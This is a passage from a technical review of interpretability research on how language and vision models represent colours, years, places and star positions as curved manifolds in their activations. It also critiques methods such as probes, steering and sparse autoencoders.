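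The bracket result is weaker than it sounds, because the main component may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth zero differed sharply from the rest, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. The result for numbers doesn't rule out the circles found in arithmetic, because Bassi and Tomar grouped numbers by their power of ten. Averaging all the numbers from 100 to 999 would largely cancel any wave that depends on the last digit.

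In all of these studies, the researchers had to know which quantity to look for, because they needed its value at every token before they could average the activations and draw a curve. Even for line breaking, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first with probes, partly because they didn't know that the model kept line width separate from character count, or that it stored the width only at newlines. They learned what to measure from the dictionary features. They describe the study as proof that such structure exists, not as a general method for finding it, and expect the approach to be much harder for concepts that have no obvious numerical scale.

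## Colour: how similarity between shades appears in activations

Colours, like character counts, can be placed on a scale, but theirs is based on human vision. In the colour space CIELAB, each shade has three coordinates, for lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two shades roughly matches how different they look to people, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable. Researchers can therefore compare the distances between activations with distances that were defined independently of any language model.

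Several kinds of model represent similar colours closer together than dissimilar ones. This would not happen if "red", "orange" and "blue" were stored as unrelated present-or-absent features, because their directions would be nearly perpendicular and red would be no more similar to orange than to blue. Each colour word could still have its own direction, since the directions for related words can overlap. It is harder to tell whether the shades between named colours have their own positions in activation space.

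### Colour words in models that have never seen a colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They used an existing dataset in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common names. They located each name in the CIELAB colour space by averaging the coordinates of the samples given that name. They then put each name into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations to get one vector per name.

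They then ranked every pair of colours by similarity, once according to the model and once according to CIELAB, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. BERT's best layer reached 0.24, meaning the rankings agreed about 62% of the time on which of two pairs was more similar, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours among the names, no significant correlation remained. But fastText, an older set of word vectors, scored 0.23, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored up to 0.17, so most of this structure seems to be available from basic text statistics.

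In a second test, a linear map from BERT's vectors to CIELAB explained 76 percentage points more of the variance than it did with shuffled colours. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the vector for each colour sample was an average of the name vectors, weighted by how many people had used each name. A sample that half the people called green and half called blue was therefore automatically halfway between those two vectors. A linear map could place the samples fairly well even if the 18 name vectors were replaced with almost any others, as long as none was a weighted sum of the rest. The counts of neighbouring words scored 70 to 72 points on the same test.

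### A loop in the order of the hue wheel

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single unit-length vector with 3,072 entries. They took colour names from an online survey and inserted each into the prompt "The color of the object is … What color is the object?"

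Along their first three principal components, the vectors formed a bent loop running from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red, which is the order of the hue wheel. Ordering the colours by wavelength would instead give a line with red at one end and violet at the other. People see purple as joining the two ends, and the model apparently learned this from text.

### From distances in the concept to distances in the activations

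Modell and colleagues used the loop to test a general theory of how a concept's values relate to its representation. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two. For hue, the values are angles, and the distance between two hues is the length of the shorter arc between them on the colour wheel. For calendar years, the values form an interval, and the distance is the number of years between them. A feature that is either present or absent has a single value.

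An active feature adds a unit vector, scaled by the feature's strength, to the activation vector. The theory's first assumption, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, is that these unit vectors form a representation manifold, where each value z has its own vector φ(z) and nearby values have nearby vectors. If the set of values is closed and bounded, nearby vectors also stand for nearby values. The representation then has the same overall form as the concept, so the curve for years cannot cross itself, and seven separate values become seven separate points. The curve or loop can otherwise bend and stretch in any way.

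The second assumption limits the stretching. For any two values closer than some small distance, it requires that

cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²)

where d is the distance between z and z′, and g is a smooth function that falls as d² increases from zero. The same g must apply everywhere, so a step of a given size has the same effect on similarity among the greens as among the reds. Abdou and colleagues used a formula of this kind when they converted CIELAB distances to similarities, exp(−0.001·d²).

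From these two assumptions, Modell and colleagues prove that

length of a path in activation space = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the same path in the concept

where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, a negative number. Going twice as far around the hue wheel therefore means going twice as far along the loop of activations.

The proof starts with a single short step. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. When d is small, g(d²) is close to 1 + g′(0)·d², so

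‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

The step in activation space is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times d, with an error of at most a constant times d². If a path of length L is divided into n equal parts, each part contributes an error of at most that constant times (L/n)², so the total error is at most the constant times L²/n. As n grows, this error shrinks to zero and the total length of the straight steps approaches the length of the curve.

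### Where straight-line distance goes wrong

The theorem uses only the behaviour of g near zero, so similarity between distant values can do almost anything. For example, suppose a network represents a hue θ by the vector

φ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2

which goes once around a circle in two dimensions and twice around another circle in two more. The cosine similarity of two hues separated by an angle D is (cos D + cos 2D)/2. For small angles in radians, this is about 1 − 1.25·D², so g′(0) is −1.25 and the constant in the theorem is √2.5, or 1.58. Starting from red, the distances are:

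| Colour | Angle from red | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | Distance along the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 30° | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Yellow | 60° | 0 | 1.41 | 1.66 |
| Green | 120° | −0.50 | 1.73 | 3.31 |
| Cyan | 180° | 0 | 1.41 | 4.97 |

Measured in a straight line, cyan is as close to red as yellow is, although cyan is opposite red on the hue wheel. Distance along the loop gives the correct order and proportions. For orange, which is close to red, the two distances are nearly equal.

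### Testing the theory

Modell and colleagues estimated distance along a curve by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For embeddings of the dates in a year, the length of this route had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For colours, they compared the length with the angle between hues and found a proportional relationship only "weakly plausible".

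Their third example was the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. The researchers then measured distance by the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve.

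They chose the logarithm after the simpler scale had failed, so the 0.99 is less impressive as a test. Someone free to choose any distance can always make the theorem's conclusion true by defining the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them. The result is informative only to the extent that the chosen distance is simple or has independent support. A logarithm is at least simple, and it makes sense that a model would separate recent years more finely.

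The estimates are also fragile, because one false link across the middle of a loop can make distant points look close. Modell and colleagues often had to remove links by hand. They also had to project the embeddings onto a few principal components first, although they saw clear structure in the components they left out.

A later experiment independently supports the idea that distance along a curve matters more than straight-line distance. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between activations in Llama 3.1 8B with distances between the model's outputs. For questions about people's ages, the correlation was 0.999 when they measured activation distance along the curve, but only 0.36 when they measured it in a straight line. For letters of the alphabet, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.71. As with their weekday results, the calculations included points from the fitted curves as well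 as real inputs. The experiment did not test colours.

### A bowl of colours in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents colour. They gave it about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color", which contain no colour names. A hex code specifies a shade by its amounts of red, green and blue, so FF0000 is pure red. For each prompt, they recorded the activation vector at the last token in layer 19 of 32.

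The main principal components showed a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. This surface has two intrinsic dimensions, while the loop of colour names has one. The difference probably arises because Modell and colleagues had removed names for dull and very bright colours, so the remaining colours differed mainly in hue.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether these activations affect the output. They grouped the colours by hue, averaged the activations in each group, and moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each average to the next. As they did so, the probabilities of seven colour words, from "red" to "purple", changed smoothly.

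The experiment shows that the model uses this part of the activation to choose a colour word. It is weaker evidence about the bowl's curvature, because each move between neighbouring averages was a straight line. The smoothness is also unsurprising, as it was for weekdays late in the network, because the model is about to name a colour.

### Prompts and colour names

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found a much weaker match with perception in the same model. They took people's descriptions of colours, such as "dark green" and "dull teal", and averaged the activations over the tokens in each description. They measured how well the similarities between descriptions matched CIELAB, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

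In samples of 122 English descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.24 at best and 0.14 in the final layer. Like Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it scored best on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them. By this measure, the layers make similarity between colours harder to detect. Llama's best score was 0.36 for descriptions containing a basic colour term such as "red" or "green", and 0.09 for the rest.

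These scores are consistent with the bowl because they compare entire vectors, which also reflect every other difference between the descriptions, whereas the loop and the bowl appear after projecting onto a few dimensions. A linear probe on Llama's fourth layer still separated warm colours from cool ones with 95% accuracy. Colour is therefore easy to read from these activations, but it accounts for only a small part of the difference between descriptions.

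The importance of basic colour terms is a bigger problem for interpreting the loop of colour names. Modell and colleagues removed names that did not obviously refer to a colour, such as those of fruits and gemstones, and some other outliers. Many everyday names for intermediate shades, such as "blue green", contain the names of the colours on either side. A model that mixed the vectors for "blue" and "green" would put "blue green" between them without representing the shade itself. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), by the same three researchers as the 2026 study, used almost a million names invented by users of a website. The match with colour space was low, and it fell further as the names became more subjective.

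The shape may also depend on the prompt. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about a thousand words into prompts that emphasised, for example, a word's sensory properties or its category. In each model, changing the prompt moved different words in different directions, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in movement. They did not study colours in particular, but both the loop and the bowl come from a single prompt template, so other prompts could stretch them differently.

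### Colours shown as pictures

Models that accept images can be shown any shade without a name or a code. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed 100 evenly spaced hues to three such models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B). For each hue, they averaged the vectors that the vision part of the model passes to the language part.

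The hues formed a closed but uneven loop, with the greens bunched together, so equal steps around the hue wheel do not produce equal changes in similarity. The second assumption of Modell and colleagues would require equal changes if distance were measured by hue angle. Similarity fell as hues got further apart, up to about 90 degrees, and then rose again in places, much as in the four-dimensional example above.

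The uneven spacing seems to be related to the models' behaviour. Savietto and colleagues asked the models which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target colour. They measured each model's confidence by how far the score of its chosen answer exceeded the average score of the others. Confidence correlated more strongly with similarity between the models' own colour vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with similarity on the hue wheel (0.60 to 0.66). However, the two similarity measures predicted which square a model would choose about equally well.

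Savietto and colleagues also took the average vectors for six colours in drawings of simple shapes and used them to steer which colours the models reported in photographs. This succeeded in 85% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model. In one case, Qwen described a red rose as blue. Directions from ordinary probes succeeded in only 3.7% of attempts on Qwen and Gemma, so a direction that detects a colour may do little to change the colour a model reports.

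### Which distance is the true one?

Whether a network's colour geometry counts as accurate depends on the reference it is compared with. Hue angle and CIELAB distance are two options, but there are others. Research on image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors, shows that this choice can matter a lot.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compares eleven encoders with a model of how people name colours, which uses 86 overlapping categories so that a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. The two masked autoencoders, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, matched the model best, with a correlation of 0.67 against at most 0.58 for the others. After controlling for CIELAB distances, the correlations were about 0.46 for the masked autoencoders and at most 0.28 for the others. People's colour categories therefore contain structure that CIELAB misses,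 and some networks also contain it.

Different encoders did well in other comparisons. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) describes how Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with people's judgements of how similar 93 colours look. Only versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, agreed with people in fine detail. In the 2026 paper's own test of the smallest colour differences people can see, DINOv2 and Perception Encoder were among the closest to people but still differed substantially from them. The studies did not all test the same networks, so their results don't strictly conflict. But a network could match people on one kind of colour distance and not on another, so a low correlation, such as the one for the colour loop, could mean that the researchers chose the wrong distance.

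### Shades between the names

For pictures, the evidence that colour is represented continuously is fairly good, because pictures can show the shades between named colours, and each shade produces its own point on the loop. But an image encoder receives the exact shade as numbers, so it would almost inevitably represent the shades in between. Savietto and colleagues measured only the output of the vision part, and the language part may still sort those shades into separate categories.

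For text, a model that blends a small number of colour directions could also produce the loop and the bowl. Suppose a model has one vector for green and another for blue, each of length one and 60 degrees apart. An equal blend of the two has length 0.87, so it lies inside the arc that joins them. Modell and colleagues worked with vectors of length one, and rescaling the blend to that length puts it exactly on the arc. The loop alone therefore doesn't show whether a model represents blue-green itself or "partly blue, partly green".

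Hex codes are a better test than names, since most codes have no name. However, Bhalla and colleagues' prompt asks for a name, so a code between green and blue may produce a blend only because the model gives some probability to both words. To check this, one could choose two codes that give the same probabilities for every colour word and see whether their activations still differ in ways that affect later answers, such as which code is closer to a third shade. Another check would be to repeat the weekday tests on colours, as Gupta and colleagues suggest. If colours also have separate states, the path-length theorem would no longer apply to them, because there is no continuous path between separate points.

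## Years and places: recovering a curve mixed with other content

The colour experiments mostly put each shade into the same sentence, so little besides the colour changed between inputs. In ordinary text, the other content varies too. At the end of "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", a language model's activation vector may represent the year 1975, but also that this is a song, the band that recorded it and much more. To find the curve for years, researchers have to separate it from this other content.

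### A sum of points on manifolds

Modell writes the activation vector x as

x = φ1(z1) + φ2(z2) + … + φm(zm) + η

Each z is the value of one concept, such as a year or a place. The function φ maps that value to a point on the concept's manifold, and η is everything else the vector represents.

The basic account of superposition is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray, φ(z) = z·w, where z is a feature's strength and w is its direction. Bhalla and colleagues use nearly the same formula and add that only a few concepts contribute to any one input. In their version, superposition begins when the total number of dimensions the manifolds span, added up one manifold at a time, exceeds the number of dimensions in the layer. A thousand concepts that span five dimensions each would total 5,000, more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2-7b.

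The simplest way to isolate one manifold is to average. If the rest of the vector is unrelated to the year, averaging over many works from 1975 gives φ(1975) plus a constant shared by all years. This worked for character counts, because any text contains plenty of examples. But with 200 works per year, the average still contains about a fourteenth of the other content, because random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the curve for years is a tenth as large as the other content, that error is about 70% of the curve's size.

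### Reading dates and coordinates

A linear readout can ignore much of the other content. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures, creative works and news stories. They trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each name to predict its coordinates or date. For comparison, they trained nonlinear probes with 256 neurons.

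A probe could reach a high R² even if the model had no map. Suppose the model has a separate, perpendicular direction for each country. A probe for latitude could then add up these directions, each multiplied by its country's latitude, and place every city at the centre of its country. The model would represent only which country a city is in, and the probe would have learned the map from its training labels.

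To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then asked where they placed that country's cities. They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and single years. Their error measure is the share of other items that the probe places closer to an item's true position than it places the item itself, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

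| Items | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
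| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Probes trained without a given country still placed it much better than chance, though they would have had no information about it if the model stored only a separate direction for each country. They tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for real coordinates, because features for larger regions could produce the same result. A direction for "in Scandinavia" would help a probe trained on Sweden to place Norway. The evidence for dates is stronger, since leaving out a whole decade or century hardly affected the probes' performance.

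The nonlinear probes did little better, so a weighted sum can recover nearly all the date and location information that either kind of probe found. The representation can still be curved, as it is for character counts. Karkada and colleagues found that linear probes could read years even from simple word vectors, where the years follow a set of waves. Each faster wave made the estimate more precise. A linear probe for the year combines these waves into one number and discards the shape they make.

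### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe asks which functions of the year a linear readout can recover, instead of testing only the year itself. The first of its two steps looks for a function f, a list of weights w and a constant b that make the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)²

as small as possible. In an ordinary probe, the researcher chooses f in advance. Here the method learns f together with the weights. It requires f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. It also penalises large weights and functions that bend sharply. After finding the best function, it looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

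The second step finds the direction that each function adds to the activation vector. For each f, it chooses the vector u that best predicts x from f(z). The estimated manifold is then

φ(z) = f1(z)·u1 + f2(z)·u2 + f3(z)·u3 + …

The second step is necessary because w and u can differ. Suppose a function of the year adds to the vector along (1, 0), while being a song adds (0.6, 0.8). To read the function without interference from songs, w must be (1, −0.75), whose dot products with the two directions are 1 and 0. The second step recovers u, which is (1, 0). Steering by adding w would also subtract 0.94 times the song direction.

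Modell applied the method to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and to 17,381 places in the mainland US, using half of each set for testing. In layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, the function of the release date that was easiest to read was almost the year itself. For places, three functions were much easier to read than the others, and the best of them had a higher R² than latitude or longitude.

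The functions are easier to interpret after a rotation, which leaves the manifold unchanged. Modell chose a rotation that made each function close to zero over most of its range. Five functions of time then separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, but only roughly, because their readouts had R² values of 0.34 to 0.44. Many of the 32 functions of location singled out individual states.

The number of functions may also explain the width of the regions. Five smooth functions over 70 years can usually combine into bumps about 12 to 14 years wide, whether or not the model treats decades as units. Similarly, 32 functions would divide the US into areas not much larger than its states. To show that the model treats decades or states as units, one would have to change the number of functions and check that the boundaries stay in place.

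The method also assumes that the year is unrelated to the rest of the vector. Suppose songs made up 70% of the works from 1965 and 40% of those from 2015. The estimated curve would then include a shift of 0.3 along the song direction, even if the model's curve for years had no component in that direction. This is a concern here because the works come from the data of Gurnee and Tegmark, who note that the types are unevenly spread over time. When they left out one type of work while training a probe on Llama 2-7b, the average error for the missing type rose from 0.224 to 0.305.

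### Steering release years

To see whether the model uses the curve, Modell asked it when 1,400 works came out and changed the activation at the end of each title to

new x = x + 100·φ(z)

where z was a target year between 1950 and 2020. The curve had three dimensions, fitted separately at each layer. An intervention counted as effective to the extent that it made the model name a year within two years of the target.

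The effect was largest around layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out, and had disappeared by layer 20. Presumably the model had already copied the date from the title to later tokens by that layer. Except when the target was in the 1950s, the change hardly affected the model's tendency to answer with some year, so it had not simply disrupted the model.

The model therefore responds to positions along the curve, but the size of the change makes the result harder to interpret. If the activation vector is a sum that includes φ(1975), subtracting φ(1975) and adding φ(1990), both at their normal size, should be enough to change the year to 1990. Adding 100 times the new point can show that these directions are able to influence the answer, but it doesn't establish that they normally determine it.

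### A timeline in GPT-2

A dictionary of directions can also separate a curve from other content. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues isolated the curve for twentieth-century years in GPT-2 by rebuilding each activation vector from only one cluster of dictionary entries, which removed most of what the other entries represented.

The curve bends through at least three dimensions, although a timeline has only one. As with the parabola, extra dimensions let a linear readout recover more functions of the value. A linear readout can recover the year from an arc in a plane, but a construction by Modell and colleagues uses p + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial up to degree p recoverable.

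### A sphere of stars

Places on Earth lie on a sphere, which no flat map can reproduce without cuts or distortion. In the forum post *There is a globe in your LLM*, a linear probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicted the three coordinates of landmarks on a globe with an average error of 535 miles. But the probe could use the whole activation vector, so it could have built a globe by combining directions that represent countries, just as easily as it could have built a flat map.

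In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) used a more constrained probe. They put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They kept only the eight strongest principal components, computed without using the objects' positions. For each object, a linear map trained on all the others predicted its position on a sphere from these components.

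In six of seven open models, R² reached 65% to 85% and the median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees. For comparison, two random points in the sky are typically 90 degrees apart. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, did much worse on this test, although it gave accurate coordinates for most of the objects when asked.

The researchers also tested whether the models use a flat star chart instead of a sphere. A flat chart has a seam, so neighbouring stars on either side of it appear at opposite edges. The coordinate that jumps at the seam explained none of the distances between activations, which rules out this kind of chart in the components they examined. They also found no consistent relationship between the activations and the stars' distances from Earth, so the sphere isn't part of a three-dimensional map of space.

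However, leaving out one object at a time is a weaker test than leaving out a whole country. When Rigel is left out, the other objects still include Betelgeuse and Orion itself. If the model only represented which constellation a star belongs to, the map could still place Rigel near the centre of Orion. Constellations typically have a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the error would be similar to the one observed. Leaving out all the objects in one part of the sky would be a stronger test.

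The sphere's purpose is also unclear. When asked directly, the models that reason before answering give far more precise coordinates than can be recovered from the sphere. When the prompts were about other subjects, such as an object's age or discovery, the sphere disappeared from the eight strongest components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich wonder whether the sphere comes from how often the names of nearby objects occur together in text, as with the circle of months.

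### How dictionaries divide a manifold

All of these methods except the dictionary cluster in GPT-2 need a known date or position for every example. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but each entry in their dictionaries is a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two main ways such a dictionary can represent a manifold.

In compact capture, the same small group of entries rebuilds every point on the manifold, using no more entries than the manifold has dimensions. The entries' strengths act as coordinates. In tiling, different entries cover different regions, as with the ten features for character counts. When the regions barely overlap, Bhalla and colleagues call the manifold "shattered". They use "dilution" for a mixture in which many entries with overlapping regions are active together and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

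A sparse autoencoder has trouble representing a circle with few directions because its strengths can't be negative. If the circle is centred on the origin, two perpendicular directions with positive strengths reach only a quarter of it. With only one direction active at a time, keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 directions, and keeping it below 1% takes 315.

To see which of these happens, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together points from known circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes in 128 dimensions. They then trained dictionaries of 512 entries, with a fixed number allowed to be active at a time. The dictionaries captured the shapes most compactly when that number was about four. With fewer active entries, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

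They then trained five designs of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they picked the most useful entries one by one and measured how much of the manifold these entries could rebuild. The share kept rising well after there were more entries than dimensions spanned by the manifold, so real dictionaries mostly dilute manifolds. Goodfire's summary of the study, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives temperature as an example. An entry labelled "Cold weather and its effects" responds at one end of the range, and an entry for extreme heat responds at the other.

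Most of the dictionaries had some entries for a year's decade and others for its last digit. A last-digit entry becomes active every ten years, for example at 1913, 1923 and 1933, so it doesn't cover one stretch of a timeline. It may instead reflect the circle that models use for the last digit of numbers in general. If so, the vector for a year is a sum of at least two parts, and some of what looks like a fragmented curve may be a correct separation of those parts.

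### Putting the pieces back together

Grouping entries that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss a manifold. Entries that capture it compactly may be perpendicular to one another, and so may entries for distant regions of a tiled one. Bhalla and colleagues instead group entries by when they are active. If si is 1 when entry i is active and −1 when it isn't, they fit the probability of each pattern of activity as proportional to

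exp(sum over pairs of Jij·si·sj + sum over entries of hi·si)

The numbers h account for how often each entry is active, and J measures the direct link between two entries after allowing for all the others. J is positive when the two tend to be active together, as in compact capture, and negative when they tend to exclude each other, as in a shattered manifold. Either sign suggests the entries belong to the same group.

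In a small test on nine entries, the top three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, these links clearly separated the concepts, while similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one the researchers hadn't looked for, about uncertainty and measurement error in science. They still regard such regrouping as a workaround, because entries that respond to several things blur the patterns of activity.

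### Learning blocks of directions

A more direct approach is to make the dictionary's basic unit a subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each. For every activation vector, the simplest version computes a vector of strengths for each block, with one entry per direction. It keeps the k blocks with the longest strength vectors and sets the others to zero. The strengths can be negative, and the method does not penalize using every direction within an active block. The length of a block's strength vector indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position on the manifold.

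On artificial sums of manifolds, three versions of this method recovered individual manifolds with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A method that treats each vector as coming from one of several subspaces, rather than as a sum of parts from several, scored only 0.38. The researchers generated these data from the same formula that motivated the blocks, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption is true.

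They then applied it to DINOv3, a vision model, and compared how many bits it took to describe the activations to a given accuracy. Many of those bits specify which entries are active. Choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 of 3,000 separate directions takes about 239. Blocks gave shorter descriptions overall, and blocks of two to four directions did best. Even with 16 directions available, the average block made substantial use of only about three.

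In InceptionV1, neurons and dictionary entries divide curves by orientation, but a single block stayed active for all orientations. As the curve rotated through a full turn, the block's output followed waves with one, two and three cycles, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance, respectively. The ten or so separate curve detectors can be seen as different readings of one continuous representation.

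Years, weekdays and months are concepts in language, so language models are a closer test. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained dictionaries with 4,096 groups of six directions on GPT-2 and compared them with ordinary dictionaries that had the same total number of directions.

| Test on GPT-2 | Groups of six | Best ordinary dictionary |
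|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept when rebuilt vectors replace the originals | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Cases where the main entries for a first letter fail to respond | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Identifying which weekday, country, colour or similar item a text mentions | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting when a unit is active from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

In the third test, the classifier could use one group or up to six ordinary entries, chosen for how well they detected the whole family. This limit on the number of entries is fair, but it disadvantages a dictionary with a separate entry for each of the seven weekdays. The last row shows a drawback of grouping. One group covered days, months, years and seasons, which makes it harder to describe than an entry for just one of these.

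In Mistral-7B, one group contained all twelve months in calendar order. In prompts that called for a month, removing this group's part of the activation lowered the probability that the model would name one from 86.1% to 40.9%. This shows that the group matters for naming months, but not that the model uses the positions between them. Other groups also responded to month names. Dalili and Mahdavi selected eight such groups in total, compared with 77 entries in an ordinary dictionary.

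Most of the evidence for blocks still comes from images, where concepts may have several dimensions because images show a three-dimensional world. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun expect other kinds of model to need different methods.

### When the method supplies the shape

Supervised methods can only find concepts that someone has named, and they can make a concept look more continuous than it is. The Manifold Probe penalises sharp bends and returns a point for every date between 1950 and 2020. If the model had only seven separate points, one for each decade, the probe would tend to join them with a smooth curve, much as researchers drew a closed curve through the seven weekdays. Blocks have no such penalty, but a plane can hold either twelve separate points for the months or a continuous circle.

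One safeguard is to test several candidate shapes. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) specifies the distances between values that each shape would produce. For a line, the distance between two dates is the time between them. For a circle, it is the straight-line distance between their positions on the circle. For separate clusters, it is 0 for equal values and 1 for all others. The method then finds the linear projection of the activations that best matches each shape's distances, and compares the shapes by their errors on new examples.

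Tiblias and colleagues found that, in three small language models, dates within a year fitted a circle best when the models were asked who had done something first, but fitted separate clusters best when the question was about seasons. The shape therefore depends on the task as well as the concept, and a curve found with one prompt may not describe the model's representation with another. The scores for different shapes were often so close that the researchers needed repeated statistical tests to choose between them, and the true shape may not have been among those they tested.

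For release dates, there is some evidence that the order along the curve doesn't come from the smoothing. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with no penalty on bends, and these placed works from a decade left out of training almost as accurately as when it was included. The probes could not have done this if each of the seven decades had its own unrelated direction, but they could have if the directions for neighbouring decades overlapped. The result is therefore clearer evidence for an ordered representation than for a continuous one.
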